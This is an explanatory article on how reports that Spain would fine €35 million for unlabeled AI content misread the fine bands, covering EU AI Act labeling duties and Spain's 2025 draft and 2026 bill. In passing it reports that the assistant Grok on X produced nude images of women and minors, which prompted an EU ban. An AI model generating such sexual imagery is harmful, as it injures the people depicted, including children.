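# The claim that Spain will fine people €35 million for unlabeled AI content

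## What Spain announced in March 2025 and how it was understood

On 11 March 2025 Spain's cabinet approved a preliminary draft of a law on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). News reports over the next two days said companies could face fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of their worldwide turnover, for failing to label AI-generated content. A broader version of the claim is that Spain has banned deepfakes altogether, or will fine anyone who shares an AI image. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that could pass as authentic. The Spanish legal term is *ultrasuplantación*. But the government's announcement put missing labels in a lower band of fines, and the cabinet had approved only a draft for consultation, which had not yet gone to parliament.

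Spain wrote the draft because of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act bans a short list of uses, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personal traits to decide, for example, who gets a subsidy. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices, employment or border control, and sets minimum transparency rules for others. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so Spain did not need to rewrite the Act as Spanish law. However, the Act sets only the maximum fines, and each member state has to set the specific penalties and name the supervisors, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *Spain proposes a new AI bill, including significant fines* the day after the announcement. In Spain, AESIA, the national agency for the supervision of AI, would do much of this work.

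Providers and deployers of AI systems have different duties over AI-generated content. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. According to AESIA's summary, *Normas de transparencia*, providers must give synthetic content a machine-readable mark and make it detectable, while deployers must disclose deepfakes and label text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or edited. So the firm behind an image generator has to mark its output, and an advertising agency that publishes a deepfake made with that generator has to tell the audience. The dispute over the €35 million is about the deployer's duty to label content.

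### The announcement of 11 March

Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, presented the draft at the press conference after the cabinet meeting. His ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, published his remarks the same day in the press release *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025). López said AI could help to research cancer and Alzheimer's disease, prevent natural disasters and discover new medicines, but people could also use it to "spread hoaxes and lies, sow hatred and attack our democracy". The short statement mentions attacks on democracy twice.

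When López called the subject topical on 11 March, the business news site Crónica Económica took this as a clear reference to AI-generated videos posted by the People's Party (PP), the main opposition party. López added that anyone could become a victim of impersonation. On 5 March the PP had posted *La isla de las corrupciones*, a parody of a television reality show set in the Dominican Republic, with leading members of the governing Socialist party as contestants. The Dominican foreign ministry condemned the video as a "vicious attack" for its use of national symbols, according to the AI Incident Database, and the PP later deleted the post. *España pide perdón a República Dominicana por video vergonzoso del PP* (Diario Digital, 2025) reported that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez apologized in Spain's name, saying he had not seen the video but had read the Dominican protest. For International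 Women's Day the PP then posted another video, in which a fake Sánchez and a fake José Luis Ábalos, a former minister, looked through a catalogue of women.

Most of the draft concerned things other than deepfakes, though anyone who had followed that week's news could easily take it for the government's answer to them. Deepfakes do not appear in the title of the press release or in the summary points beneath it, which concern the fit with EU law, support for innovation and a test environment for AI firms. The preamble of the draft, *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, opens with AI's potential for growth and productivity.

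The body of the press release begins with prohibited practices, such as a chatbot that identifies users with a gambling addiction and uses subliminal techniques to lure them onto a gambling site. The ministry put the fines for these practices at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The release then covers high-risk systems, with a single paragraph on deepfakes near the end of that part. In it, the ministry classed as a "serious" infringement any failure to correctly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that show real or invented people saying or doing things they never did, or in places they never were. Quoting the AI Act, the ministry said the label must be clear and appear by the viewer's first exposure to the content.

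In that paragraph, the ministry did not say how large the fine would be or who would have to label the content. It gave no figure because the range for serious infringements, which stops at €7.5 million, appears directly above. Much of the later confusion goes back to these two omissions. The ministry stated clearly that the draft would go through consultation on an urgent timetable, return to the cabinet for approval as a bill, and only then go to parliament. The cabinet gave that second approval on 26 May 2026 and sent a revised bill to Congress (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

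### The Reuters report and its spread

Most readers outside Spain learned of the draft from one news agency story, Reuters' *Spain to impose massive fines for not labelling AI-generated content* (2025). It opened by saying that the government had approved "massive fines on companies" that use AI-generated content without proper labels, in an effort to curb deepfakes. Reuters later reported that the bill made this a "serious offence", with fines of up to €35 million ($38.2 million) or 7% of global annual turnover. The "serious" classification matches the ministry's paragraph on deepfakes, but the fines match its passage on prohibited practices. Reuters also cut the cancer research and new medicines from López's statement, so the danger to democracy made up half of what remained. The story did mention that the lower house still had to approve the bill.

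As other outlets picked up the story, they dropped different qualifications. The headline on the Australian technology site Cyber Daily, *Spain to fine those who do not label AI-generated content* (2025), did not mention companies, although the article's first sentence did. In the United States, BGR's *Spain's new anti-deepfake law gives massive fines for unlabeled AI content* (2025) stated that Spain "has a new law", then explained further down that the lower house had yet to vote and that the bill would not ban deepfakes. In Argentina, the headline in La Voz, *La ley de gobernanza de IA de España obligará a etiquetar*, extended the labeling duty to all content created with AI.

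Neither house of the Spanish parliament had received the bill, but two publications reported that one house had already approved it, and they disagreed about which. The Olive Press wrote in *Spain threatens huge fines for not labelling AI-generated content* (2025) that Congress had passed the bill and the Senate would consider it next. The news-standards body IPTC wrote in *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* that the Senate had approved it and Congress would consider it next.

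The amount was the error that lasted longest, partly because it seemed to have a second source. Euronews, in a story that Youboox carried as *Spain could fine AI companies up to €35 million in fines* (2025), gave a range for mislabeling of €7.5 million to €35 million, or 2% to 7% of turnover. The lower end of that range is not in the Reuters report, so a reader comparing the two could suppose that Euronews had checked the figure against the Spanish documents. The range comes from the press release's passage on prohibited practices. The same Euronews story correctly gave €500,000 to €7.5 million for a firm that runs biometric attendance checks without human supervision, an example that the ministry had placed in the same grade as missing labels. The legal blog platform LexBlog repeated the Euronews range for mislabeling. The photography site PetaPixel, in *Spain to Fine Companies $38.2 Million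 for Unlabeled AI-Generated Images*, quoted the ministry's sentence on deepfakes in English but kept the Reuters figure.

The €35 million figure persisted even though a correct account was available almost at once. Linklaters listed unlabeled deepfakes among the serious infringements, right after giving the lower range of fines. Crónica Económica told Spanish readers explicitly that a missing label would bring a fine of between €500,000 and €7.5 million.

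Six months later, Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid, used the larger figure in *Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (2025), a column for the newspaper El Español. He wrote that Spain proposed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for "those who do not label" AI content properly, and he doubted that the fines would work. He argued that AESIA could hardly act against an election deepfake spread from a server in another country, and that digital marks are easy to erase or alter. He expected large platforms to cope with the rules, while start-ups would have to pay for labeling tools without knowing exactly what counts as AI-generated. He also thought it contradictory for the government to offer about €150 million in AI subsidies while threatening the same firms with penalties he considered disproportionate. He preferred media literacy, transparent platforms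 and international cooperation.

Some of this criticism holds even with the correct figure, because foreign servers and erasable marks are a problem for a fine of any size. The complaint about "astronomical" fines is weaker, since the maximum for a missing label is €7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the sum Dans quoted, though a fine that large would still ruin many start-ups. His claim that Spain had gone a step further than the EU on generated content is weaker still, because the labeling duty in the ministry's announcement is the one in the AI Act. For the same reason, anyone who objects to the burden of labeling is mostly objecting to EU law.

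### Three readings of the draft

Taken literally, the coverage means that Spain will impose fines of up to €35 million for a missing label. This reading is reasonable because it relies on an international news agency that had covered the minister's press conference. The €35 million figure appears in the draft and is also the highest fine in the AI Act. The ministry called missing labels a "serious" infringement, which sounds like the top grade to anyone who does not know that the draft also has a higher one, "very serious".

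A more alarming reading is that Spain has created a new ban on deepfakes that applies to anyone who posts an AI image. López himself had encouraged the idea of a ban. On 25 February 2025, presenting a different draft on digital services and the media, he said that the European AI law "already fixes the prohibition of the use of deepfakes", as Segre reported in *Aprovat avantprojecte llei per combatre els deep fake i exigir transparència*. In his next sentence he described a duty on the "creators" of audio and video to identify AI content. That is a labeling rule, not a prohibition, but many private people would call themselves "creators". AESIA has since used similarly broad language, telling citizens in its leaflet *¿Hablamos con una IA?* that all multimedia content generated or manipulated by AI must carry a label.

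Bans on some deepfakes were also on the way, and they are easy to confuse with the March draft. Two weeks after López's announcement, the justice minister, Félix Bolaños, presented a separate bill to make sexual or gravely degrading deepfakes a crime, as ensegundos.do reported in *España castigará los videos sexuales falsos elaborados con IA* (2025). In May 2026 EU negotiators accepted a Spanish amendment to the AI Act against sexual deepfakes, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced in *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los 'deepfakes'* (2026). Private individuals can already be penalized under data-protection law. Uploading or forwarding a recognizable person's image counts as processing personal data, even if AI made the image and however trivial the purpose, according to the Spanish data protection agency's guide, AEPD,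 *Uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas IA*. A press headline collected in AEPD's *Premio comunicación 2025 Carlos del Castillo* concerns a €2,000 fine on the parents of a minor who had made an AI nude of a classmate. These rules are separate from the labeling duty, but together they make it reasonable to believe that Spain punishes people for AI images.

It is hard to tell how many people drew that conclusion from the March announcement. Some comments under Slashdot's repost of the Reuters story, *Spain To Impose Massive Fines For Not Labeling AI-Generated Content*, come close to it. One commenter joked that anyone who accepted a predictive-text suggestion in a LinkedIn post had better label it as AI-generated, and another asked whether Spain could fine fake influencers too. Both comments are jokes, and the first commenter went on to pity Spanish businesses, so the comments are weak evidence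 of a sincere belief.

A more modest reading is that the draft only enforces EU duties on companies. The ministry's own description supports this, since it presented the draft as adapting Spanish legislation to a European regulation already in force. Linklaters described the division of labor between the two in the same way. Fines set as a share of turnover also suggest that the draft was written with businesses in mind, and Reuters referred to companies throughout.

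This reading is the usual correction to the alarming one. *Spain's AI Detection Requirement* (2025), a blog post by AI or Not, a firm that sells AI-detection software, says that those liable are "Companies, not individual users". The firm credited López with making this clear, but the words it quoted as his are the AI Act's wording on when a label must appear, and they do not mention companies or anyone else. "Companies" is also a rough translation of "deployers". The PP, whose videos made the subject topical, is a political party, not a company, and Crónica Económica attached the percentage of turnover to breaches by a company, which suggests that others might owe the fixed sum.

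Interpretations differ on the amount of the fine, which people and content the duty covers, and the legal status of the text. A source can be nearly right on one of these and wrong on another. AI or Not, for example, reassured individual users but still gave the fine as €35 million in the same post.

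## How large the fine for a missing label would be

Under the preliminary draft of March 2025, the fine for a missing label would have been between €500,001 and €7.5 million, or between 1% and 2% of worldwide turnover for a large company. The €35 million in the headlines was the maximum fine for prohibited practices, the uses of AI that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. In Article 13 of the draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública set three grades of infringement but four bands of fines, because it split the "very serious" grade in two.

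| Grade of infringement | Fixed range | Share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious: prohibited practices | €7,500,001 to €35,000,000 | 2% to 7% |
| Very serious: high-risk systems | €7,500,001 to €15,000,000 | 2% to 3% |
| Serious | €500,001 to €7,500,000 | 1% to 2% |
| Minor | €6,000 to €500,000 | 0.5% to 1% |

Article 14.1 lists the breaches in the €35 million band, and unlabeled content is not among them. All the listed breaches concern Article 5 of the AI Act, and most are about law enforcement using real-time biometric identification in public places, for example without prior authorization.

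The serious infringements include a provider's failure to mark synthetic content (Article 16.1(c)) and a deployer's failure to label it (Article 20.1(b)). Providers and deployers would therefore have faced the same range of fines for these failures.

The ministry planned to warn small firms instead of fining them for minor infringements, but a missing label was graded too serious to qualify.

### How €35 million became attached to labels

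The error probably began with the layout of the 11 March press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. The passage on prohibited practices gives a range of €7.5 million to €35 million without naming the grade of offence. The words "very serious" first appear on the next page, beside a range that ends at €15 million. A journalist who read that missing labels were "serious" could not tell from the release that the €35 million maximum was for a higher grade.

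The correct range was just above the deepfake paragraph, but it was easy to miss because it came under the heading "High-risk systems", next to examples about attendance checks and industrial robots.

Reuters seems to have given the wrong fine for missing labels because its reporter took unlabeled content to be one of the practices the bill bans, for which €35 million would have been right. After giving the fine, Reuters reported that the bill "also bans other practices", such as subliminal techniques, and the word "other" implies that unlabeled content is banned too. The story does not mention the €7.5 million maximum.

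In its story on Youboox, Euronews either misread the release in the same way or looked up the Reuters figure there and copied the range it appeared in.

The release was confusing, but Linklaters and Crónica Económica both distinguished between the two bands of fines, and the draft is unambiguous about which one applies to a first offense.

### The EU ceiling

Spain could not lawfully have adopted the fine that Reuters reported. Article 99 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, sets maximum fines for the whole EU, and member states must stay within them. The maximum for breaching the transparency duties in Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to the practices prohibited by Article 5.

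The draft's maximum fines for a missing label were lower than the AI Act's. The fixed maximum was half the EU amount, and the maximum percentage was two-thirds of the EU percentage. But the draft also set minimum fines, which the AI Act does not require for these breaches. A medium-sized offender that did not qualify for the rule for small firms would have been fined at least €500,001 for a single unlabeled deepfake, however slight the harm. The authority would have had to consider factors such as the number of people affected, the offender's intent and any financial gain, but it could only have adjusted the fine within the range.

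The percentages would not have applied to a political party, because it is not a company. If the labeling duty covered a video like the People's Party's island parody, the party would have faced a fine in the fixed range, which started at €500,000. People who corrected the €35 million figure rarely mentioned this minimum, though it would have mattered more than the maximum for most offenders.

### What firms of different sizes would pay

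In the draft, the percentages replaced the fixed sums only for companies, and only when the top percentage exceeded the fixed maximum. For a serious infringement, this applied to companies with a turnover above €375 million, because 2% of €375 million is €7.5 million, the fixed maximum. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would have faced a fine of €10 million to €20 million. At the 7% given in the news reports, its maximum fine would have been €70 million.

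If the offender belonged to a group of companies, the whole group's turnover counted. The ministry explained in the preamble that large companies might otherwise act through small subsidiaries and receive fines too low to deter them.

For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the lower of the two figures would have applied instead of the higher. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would have been fined 1% to 2% of that, or €20,000 to €40,000, far below the fixed range. The Spanish wording is only that the fine "may" be the lower figure, but the ministry based the rule on Article 99(6) of the AI Act, which makes the lower figure the limit. The €7.5 million maximum would therefore not have threatened the start-ups that Enrique Dans worried about in his column. A €40,000 fine could still have hurt them, and the lower limit would not have reduced the cost of labeling tools.

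The government has since reduced the fines for large companies. Congress published the revised bill in its official bulletin on 12 June 2026, as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Missing marks and missing labels are still serious infringements, under Articles 17.1(b) and 21.1(b). Article 30.1(c) sets the fine for a serious infringement at up to €7.5 million or, for a company, up to 1% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The bill has no minimum fines.

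The table compares the maximum fines and includes the draft's minimums where they applied. The lower figure applies to the €2 million firm in every column, but the other firms are too large for that rule.

| Worldwide turnover | Missing label, 2025 draft | Missing label, 2026 bill (maximum) | EU ceiling for a missing label | Maximum at the reported €35 million or 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €20,000 to €40,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
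| €300 million | €500,001 to €7.5 million | €7.5 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €1 billion | €10 million to €20 million | €10 million | €30 million | €70 million |
| €1.75 billion | €17.5 million to €35 million | €17.5 million | €52.5 million | €122.5 million |
| €10 billion | €100 million to €200 million | €100 million | €300 million | €700 million |

For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine in the bill is the same as the minimum fine in the draft. Offenders could also get reductions for paying promptly or putting the problem right, according to the ministry's announcement of the bill, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). If an offender does not correct the breach, the authority may add repeated penalties, each up to 10% of the original fine.

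The same announcement could easily restart the old confusion, because the ministry gave no figure for the middle grade, which covers missing labels. It gave only €35 million or 7% for "the most serious cases" and €500,000 or 0.5% for the mildest.

Article 17.1(b) of the bill cites the wrong paragraph of the AI Act for the marking duty. It cites Article 50(1), which is about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Marking is in Article 50(2), which the 2025 draft cited correctly. The drafters probably copied the number from the point above. The bill describes the offense clearly enough, but a provider facing a large fine would surely raise the mistake.

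The EU also extended the lower-figure rule to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the "small and medium-sized" category. It did so in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, for missing labels and similar breaches but not for prohibited practices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the EU ceiling for a missing label is now 3% of turnover, or €3 million. The Spanish bill applies the lower-figure rule only to small and medium-sized firms, and that rule alone would allow a fine of €7.5 million for this company. Article 30.7 of the bill should prevent that, since it requires all fines to stay within the limits of Article 99 of the AI Act.

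### Routes to €35 million

Very large companies could be fined €35 million for a missing label, but not at the 7% rate given in news reports, which is wrong for a company of any size. Under the draft, 2% of turnover exceeded €35 million once a company's turnover passed €1.75 billion. Under the 2026 bill, which sets a 1% rate, turnover would have to exceed €3.5 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the draft range was €1 billion to €2 billion.

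Some of the largest firms might not receive a Spanish fine, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the European Commission's AI Office power to fine the operators it supervises directly. For a missing label, the office would apply the EU ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is higher than Spain's.

It is unclear which band of fines would have applied to repeat offenses. Under Article 14.3 of the 2025 draft, a serious infringement became "very serious" if the offender had received a final penalty for one of the same nature within the previous two years. This would have covered a company that was fined for unlabeled deepfakes and published more of them within two years. But Article 13 has one very serious band for prohibited practices and another for high-risk systems, and an unlabeled deepfake does not normally involve either.

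This may have been an oversight, since Article 13 also cites Articles 8 to 21 for the classification of infringements, which is actually in Articles 14 to 26. The high-risk band would have been the more plausible choice for a repeated labeling offense, because its maximum of €15 million or 3% is exactly the EU ceiling for such a breach. The €35 million band would have exceeded that ceiling. A company could also have argued that no band covered its case, since Spanish law requires a statute to define both the offense and the penalty.

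The news reports were still wrong to give €35 million as the fine for simply failing to label AI content. The government has also dropped the rule that repeat offending changes the grade of the offence. In the 2026 bill, repeat offending is one of the factors the authority weighs when it sets the fine, under Article 31.1(j).

The best case for linking deepfakes with €35 million is the EU's later ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, agreed on 7 May 2026 at Spain's initiative with French backing. The ministry connected the ban to the outcry over Grok, the assistant on the social network X, which had produced nude images of women and minors. The final text adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply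 from 2 December 2026 and, as prohibited practices, fall under the €35 million ceiling, the EU's highest.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so generating such an image by accident does not count. Labeling does not affect whether the ban applies, so a sexual deepfake made without consent is illegal even if it is labeled. Explicit consent takes an adult sexual deepfake outside the ban but does not remove the duty to label it. The ban also came more than a year after the Reuters story, so the story cannot have been about it.

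Article 14 of the Spanish bill published in June ties the €35 million band to points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act. That list does not include points (ba) and (bb), which the EU inserted for the new bans. The government sent the bill to Congress before the EU text was final, which may explain the omission. Congress would have to add the two points to remove any doubt about the Spanish penalty for sexual deepfakes.

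## Who would have to label, and what

The AI Act's duty to label AI content covers only deepfakes and some published text, and it applies only to people and organizations that use AI for more than personal purposes. Spain's preliminary draft and the 2026 bill set penalties for breaching this duty but do not widen it. Under the bill, the authorities could fine a self-employed influencer, so the usual correction that the rules apply only to companies is wrong, although it was roughly right for the draft.

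The duties are in Article 50 of the Act, and the fullest official explanation of them is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and has included a Spanish version since at least 5 November.

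### Marking by providers

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark almost all the images, audio, video and text their systems produce, whether or not the content could deceive anyone. The European Commission gives the example of deepfakes on a personal Christmas card. The provider of the AI system must mark them, but the person who makes the card does not have to label them.

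Providers do not have to mark output if the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A company that retrains another firm's image generator and releases it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system and must mark its output.

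Providers must put a machine-readable mark in nearly all AI content, which may be part of why people believe that all of it needs a label. But viewers must be able to see or hear a label without special tools, so a deployer who publishes a deepfake cannot rely on the provider's mark.

### Labeling deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Under Article 3(60), content is a deepfake only if it resembles existing people, things, places or events and someone is likely to mistake it for authentic or truthful. An AI image that resembles nothing real, or that nobody would take for real, needs no label.

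The European Commission interprets the first half of this definition broadly, to cover content showing a person or thing that could plausibly exist. A realistic but invented face therefore counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese would not. Spain's ministry took a similar view in its March 2025 press release, which referred to real and invented people. But the Act uses the word "existing", and a deployer fined over an invented face could ask a court to read it literally.

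Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on the context and the audience. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant, so someone who didn't mean to fool anyone may still have to add a label. Photorealism makes content more likely to be a deepfake but is not decisive. Deployers must consider everyone who can be expected to see the content, including children and older people, and it can be enough that the content would mislead only those groups.

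The definition of a deepfake covers more than faces and voices. If an advertiser uses AI to make a product look better than it is, the Commission considers the image a deepfake. An advertiser can show a real car against an AI-generated background without creating a deepfake, provided the car looks as it does in life. Minor edits such as color correction, noise reduction or removing a passerby usually do not count, although heavier editing of the background in a news photograph may.

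### Art, satire and text

A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, though people sometimes mistake it for an exemption. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so without spoiling the work. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to recognize the work as art or satire from its style, its setting or their own expectations, and purely commercial or informative content does not qualify. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labeling rule applies.

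Article 50(4) also has a separate rule for text. A deployer must label AI-generated or manipulated text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and an AI-generated storm warning that a weather service posts on social media. It does not cover AI-written fantasy novels or most advertising copy. Private correspondence and internal company documents do not count as published.

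Even public-interest text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it, provided that someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the review to include at least fact-checking, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if the publisher has an AI system rewrite the substance of the text after an editor has approved it. A newspaper that properly checks its AI-assisted articles therefore has little to label. A website has to label every AI article on EU policy that it publishes without anyone reading it first.

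### When the label must appear

Article 50(5) requires the label to be clear and to appear by the time a person is first exposed to the content. This applies to each new viewer, so a single announcement on the day of publication is not enough. A label at the start of a video is normally sufficient, but if viewers are likely to join partway through, the European Commission wants the deployer to repeat it later where possible. A notice in the terms of use does not count, because people can easily miss it.

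Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Under the code, providers should generally apply several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain text, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have formally assessed the code as adequate for showing compliance. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in other ways and can expect more questions from the authorities. Following the code may also count in a company's favor when an authority sets a fine.

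### What the Spanish texts add

Neither Spanish text creates its own labeling duty. In Article 1 of the preliminary draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública described the law's purpose as penalizing breaches of the AI Act and regulating police use of real-time biometric identification. Article 20.1(b) defines the offense of failing to label as a breach of Article 50(4) of the Act. Article 10, on prohibited practices, refers to the bans in Article 5 of the Act, which did not include deepfakes at the time. The draft therefore did not ban deepfakes, and a properly labeled one would have complied with it.

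The 2026 bill follows the same method. Its preamble, as published by the Congreso de los Diputados, states that the law adds no requirements to those of the EU regulation. Article 21.1(b) of the bill mentions text that informs the public on matters of public interest but leaves out the exception for human review. A newspaper that meets the conditions of that exception still commits no offense, because the offense is a breach of Article 50(4) of the EU regulation. Someone who read only the Spanish article might wrongly conclude that every AI-assisted news story needs a label.

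### Companies, freelancers and private individuals

Under Article 3(4) of the AI Act, a deployer can be a company, a public authority, another body or an individual. Both this definition and Article 2(10) exclude personal, non-professional use, so an individual counts as a deployer only when using AI professionally.

The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is otherwise engaged in a business, trade or freelance occupation. It sets no minimum income, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist who earns a little from advertising on a video channel would count. The Commission says individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media do not have to label them. A large audience does not in itself make the use professional.

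This leaves a considerable gap in protection against the political lies that the minister, Óscar López, warned about. A party that publishes a fake speech must label it, but an unpaid supporter who makes the same video alone and posts it from a personal account probably does not have to. The Commission's social media example supports this reading, though one could argue that campaigning is not "purely personal".

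The labeling duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides to use the AI system and controls how it is used. People who only share AI content are not deployers. A platform, broadcaster or private person who passes on someone else's deepfake therefore has no labeling duty under Article 50, even if they do it for a living, although other laws or professional codes may require a label. The Commission only encourages them to keep existing labels. This is a more complete answer than the personal-use exclusion to the claim that Spain will fine anyone who shares an AI image.

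Spain's two texts differ on which deployers the authorities could punish. In Article 3 of the preliminary draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública limited the law to legal persons and public-sector bodies. A legal person is an organization with its own legal identity, such as a company, an association or a political party. It was therefore fair to tell individuals worried about a fine that the law covered "only companies", though that left out parties, charities and public bodies. The AI Act would have required a self-employed person to label, but the Spanish law would not have penalized them for failing to do so.

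The bill removes this limit. Article 3 applies the law to providers, deployers and other operators as the AI Act defines them, and the Act's definition of a deployer includes individuals. A change in the rules on publicity also suggests that individuals can be fined. The draft required the authorities to publish every offender's identity. In the version before the Congreso de los Diputados, the authorities report an offender's identity to AESIA only "when it is a legal person", a qualification that would be unnecessary if they could fine only legal persons.

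A freelancer would be very unlikely to face a fine in the millions. The bill uses an EU definition of "company" that covers anyone engaged in an economic activity, including the self-employed. Freelancers would therefore fall under the rule for small firms, which limits the fine to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. For a missing label, a freelancer with a turnover of €60,000 would face a maximum fine of 1% of that, or €600.

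Public bodies also have to label deepfakes, but they would not pay fines under either text. The authorities would give them a warning and order corrective measures.

### Four examples

The table shows how these rules apply to four cases in which the person or organization named made the content with AI and published it without a label.

| Case | Did it need a label? | Fine possible under the 2025 draft? | Fine possible under the 2026 bill? |
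|---|---|---|---|
| A private joke image posted online | No | No | No |
| A paid influencer's deepfake advertisement | Yes | Only if the influencer worked through a company | Yes |
| A newspaper's AI illustration that deceives nobody | No | No | No |
| A party's realistic fake video of a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The joke image may well be a deepfake if, for instance, it shows a friend being arrested. It needs no label because the person who made it is not acting professionally, but it would need one if it appeared on an account that regularly earned its owner money.

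An influencer's advertisement is professional use, and the European Commission lists an AI-generated depiction of a celebrity influencer in an advertisement as an example of a deepfake. The lighter rule for creative works would rarely apply. The Commission says it does not cover a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer simply tests a sponsored product. If an advertising agency made the video and the influencer only posted it, the agency would be the deployer. A brand that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI does not have to label it.

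The newspaper is a deployer, but it would not have to label a cartoon of a historical event, because the cartoon is not a deepfake. It would have to label a photorealistic AI picture of a riot that never happened, even if an editor had approved it. The exception for human review covers only text, so the newspaper could publish a carefully checked AI article without a label.

The party's video is the hardest case because the answer depends so much on how realistic it is. The exclusion for personal use covers only individuals, not parties. A video of a rival giving a speech that never took place is close to one of the Commission's examples of a deepfake and needs a full label. The People's Party's island parody could well qualify for the lighter rule on satire. The party could also argue that the video isn't a deepfake because nobody would think it was real. However, the Commission's example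 of a satirical deepfake is an image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies, so the Commission evidently expects some disclosure even when the joke is obvious. A line in the credits might be enough for a video shown in full, but a party that expected people to see it in short clips would be safer with a small label on screen throughout.

The bill would let anyone, including the rival, report the video through a single complaints window at AESIA, but complaining would not by itself make them a party to any penalty proceedings.

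### Private liability under other laws

People who have no labeling duty can still be liable for a deepfake in Spain. The European Commission notes that the exclusion for personal use does not affect other EU or national law, and that a label does not make an unlawful deepfake lawful. Apart from the data-protection rules already described, Spain's law on honor, privacy and image may allow the person shown to sue. Some deepfakes, such as sexual images of children, are criminal.

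The documented Spanish case is the €2,000 data-protection fine over a minor's AI-generated nude image of a classmate. The AI Act would not have required the minor to label the image, because the minor was not acting professionally. A label would not have prevented the harm, which came from making a sexual image of a real child, whether or not viewers knew it was fake.

Several of these laws can apply to the same deepfake. If the authority handling a labeling case thinks someone may have committed a crime, Article 33 of the bill requires it to refer the matter and suspend its own proceedings until the criminal case is over. The authority also cannot punish the same person twice for the same act on the same legal grounds. An influencer who used a celebrity's face without permission could still be fined for the missing label and sued by the celebrity for damages, since a civil claim is not a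 second punishment.

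## Whether the fines are in force

Spain has no fine in force for a missing AI label. The bill that would have created one lapsed in October 2026, when the government dissolved parliament for an early election. But the duty to label comes from the EU's AI Act and has applied in Spain since 2 August 2026. A company that publishes an unlabeled deepfake in Spain therefore breaks EU law, but AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, has no Spanish statute under which to fine it.

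### The EU duty

When the reports about €35 million appeared in March 2025, the EU's AI Act did not yet require anyone to label deepfakes. The Act had entered into force in August 2024, but its parts began to apply on different dates. Article 50, which contains the marking and labeling duties, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, almost seventeen months after the Spanish announcement. The ministry was right to call the regulation "already in force", but readers could easily have concluded that the labeling duty already applied too.

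The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union then changed several of the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July. The longest delays were for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The date for labeling did not change. A legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), described transparency as the main new compliance task for 2 August.

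The duties to mark and label AI content now both apply in full. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, while providers of newer systems had to do so immediately. Deployers got no extra time, so for four months an advertising agency might have had to label a deepfake made with an image generator that did not yet mark its images.

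### The Spanish bill

The Spanish penalties had a separate timetable, and at no stage did they acquire legal force.

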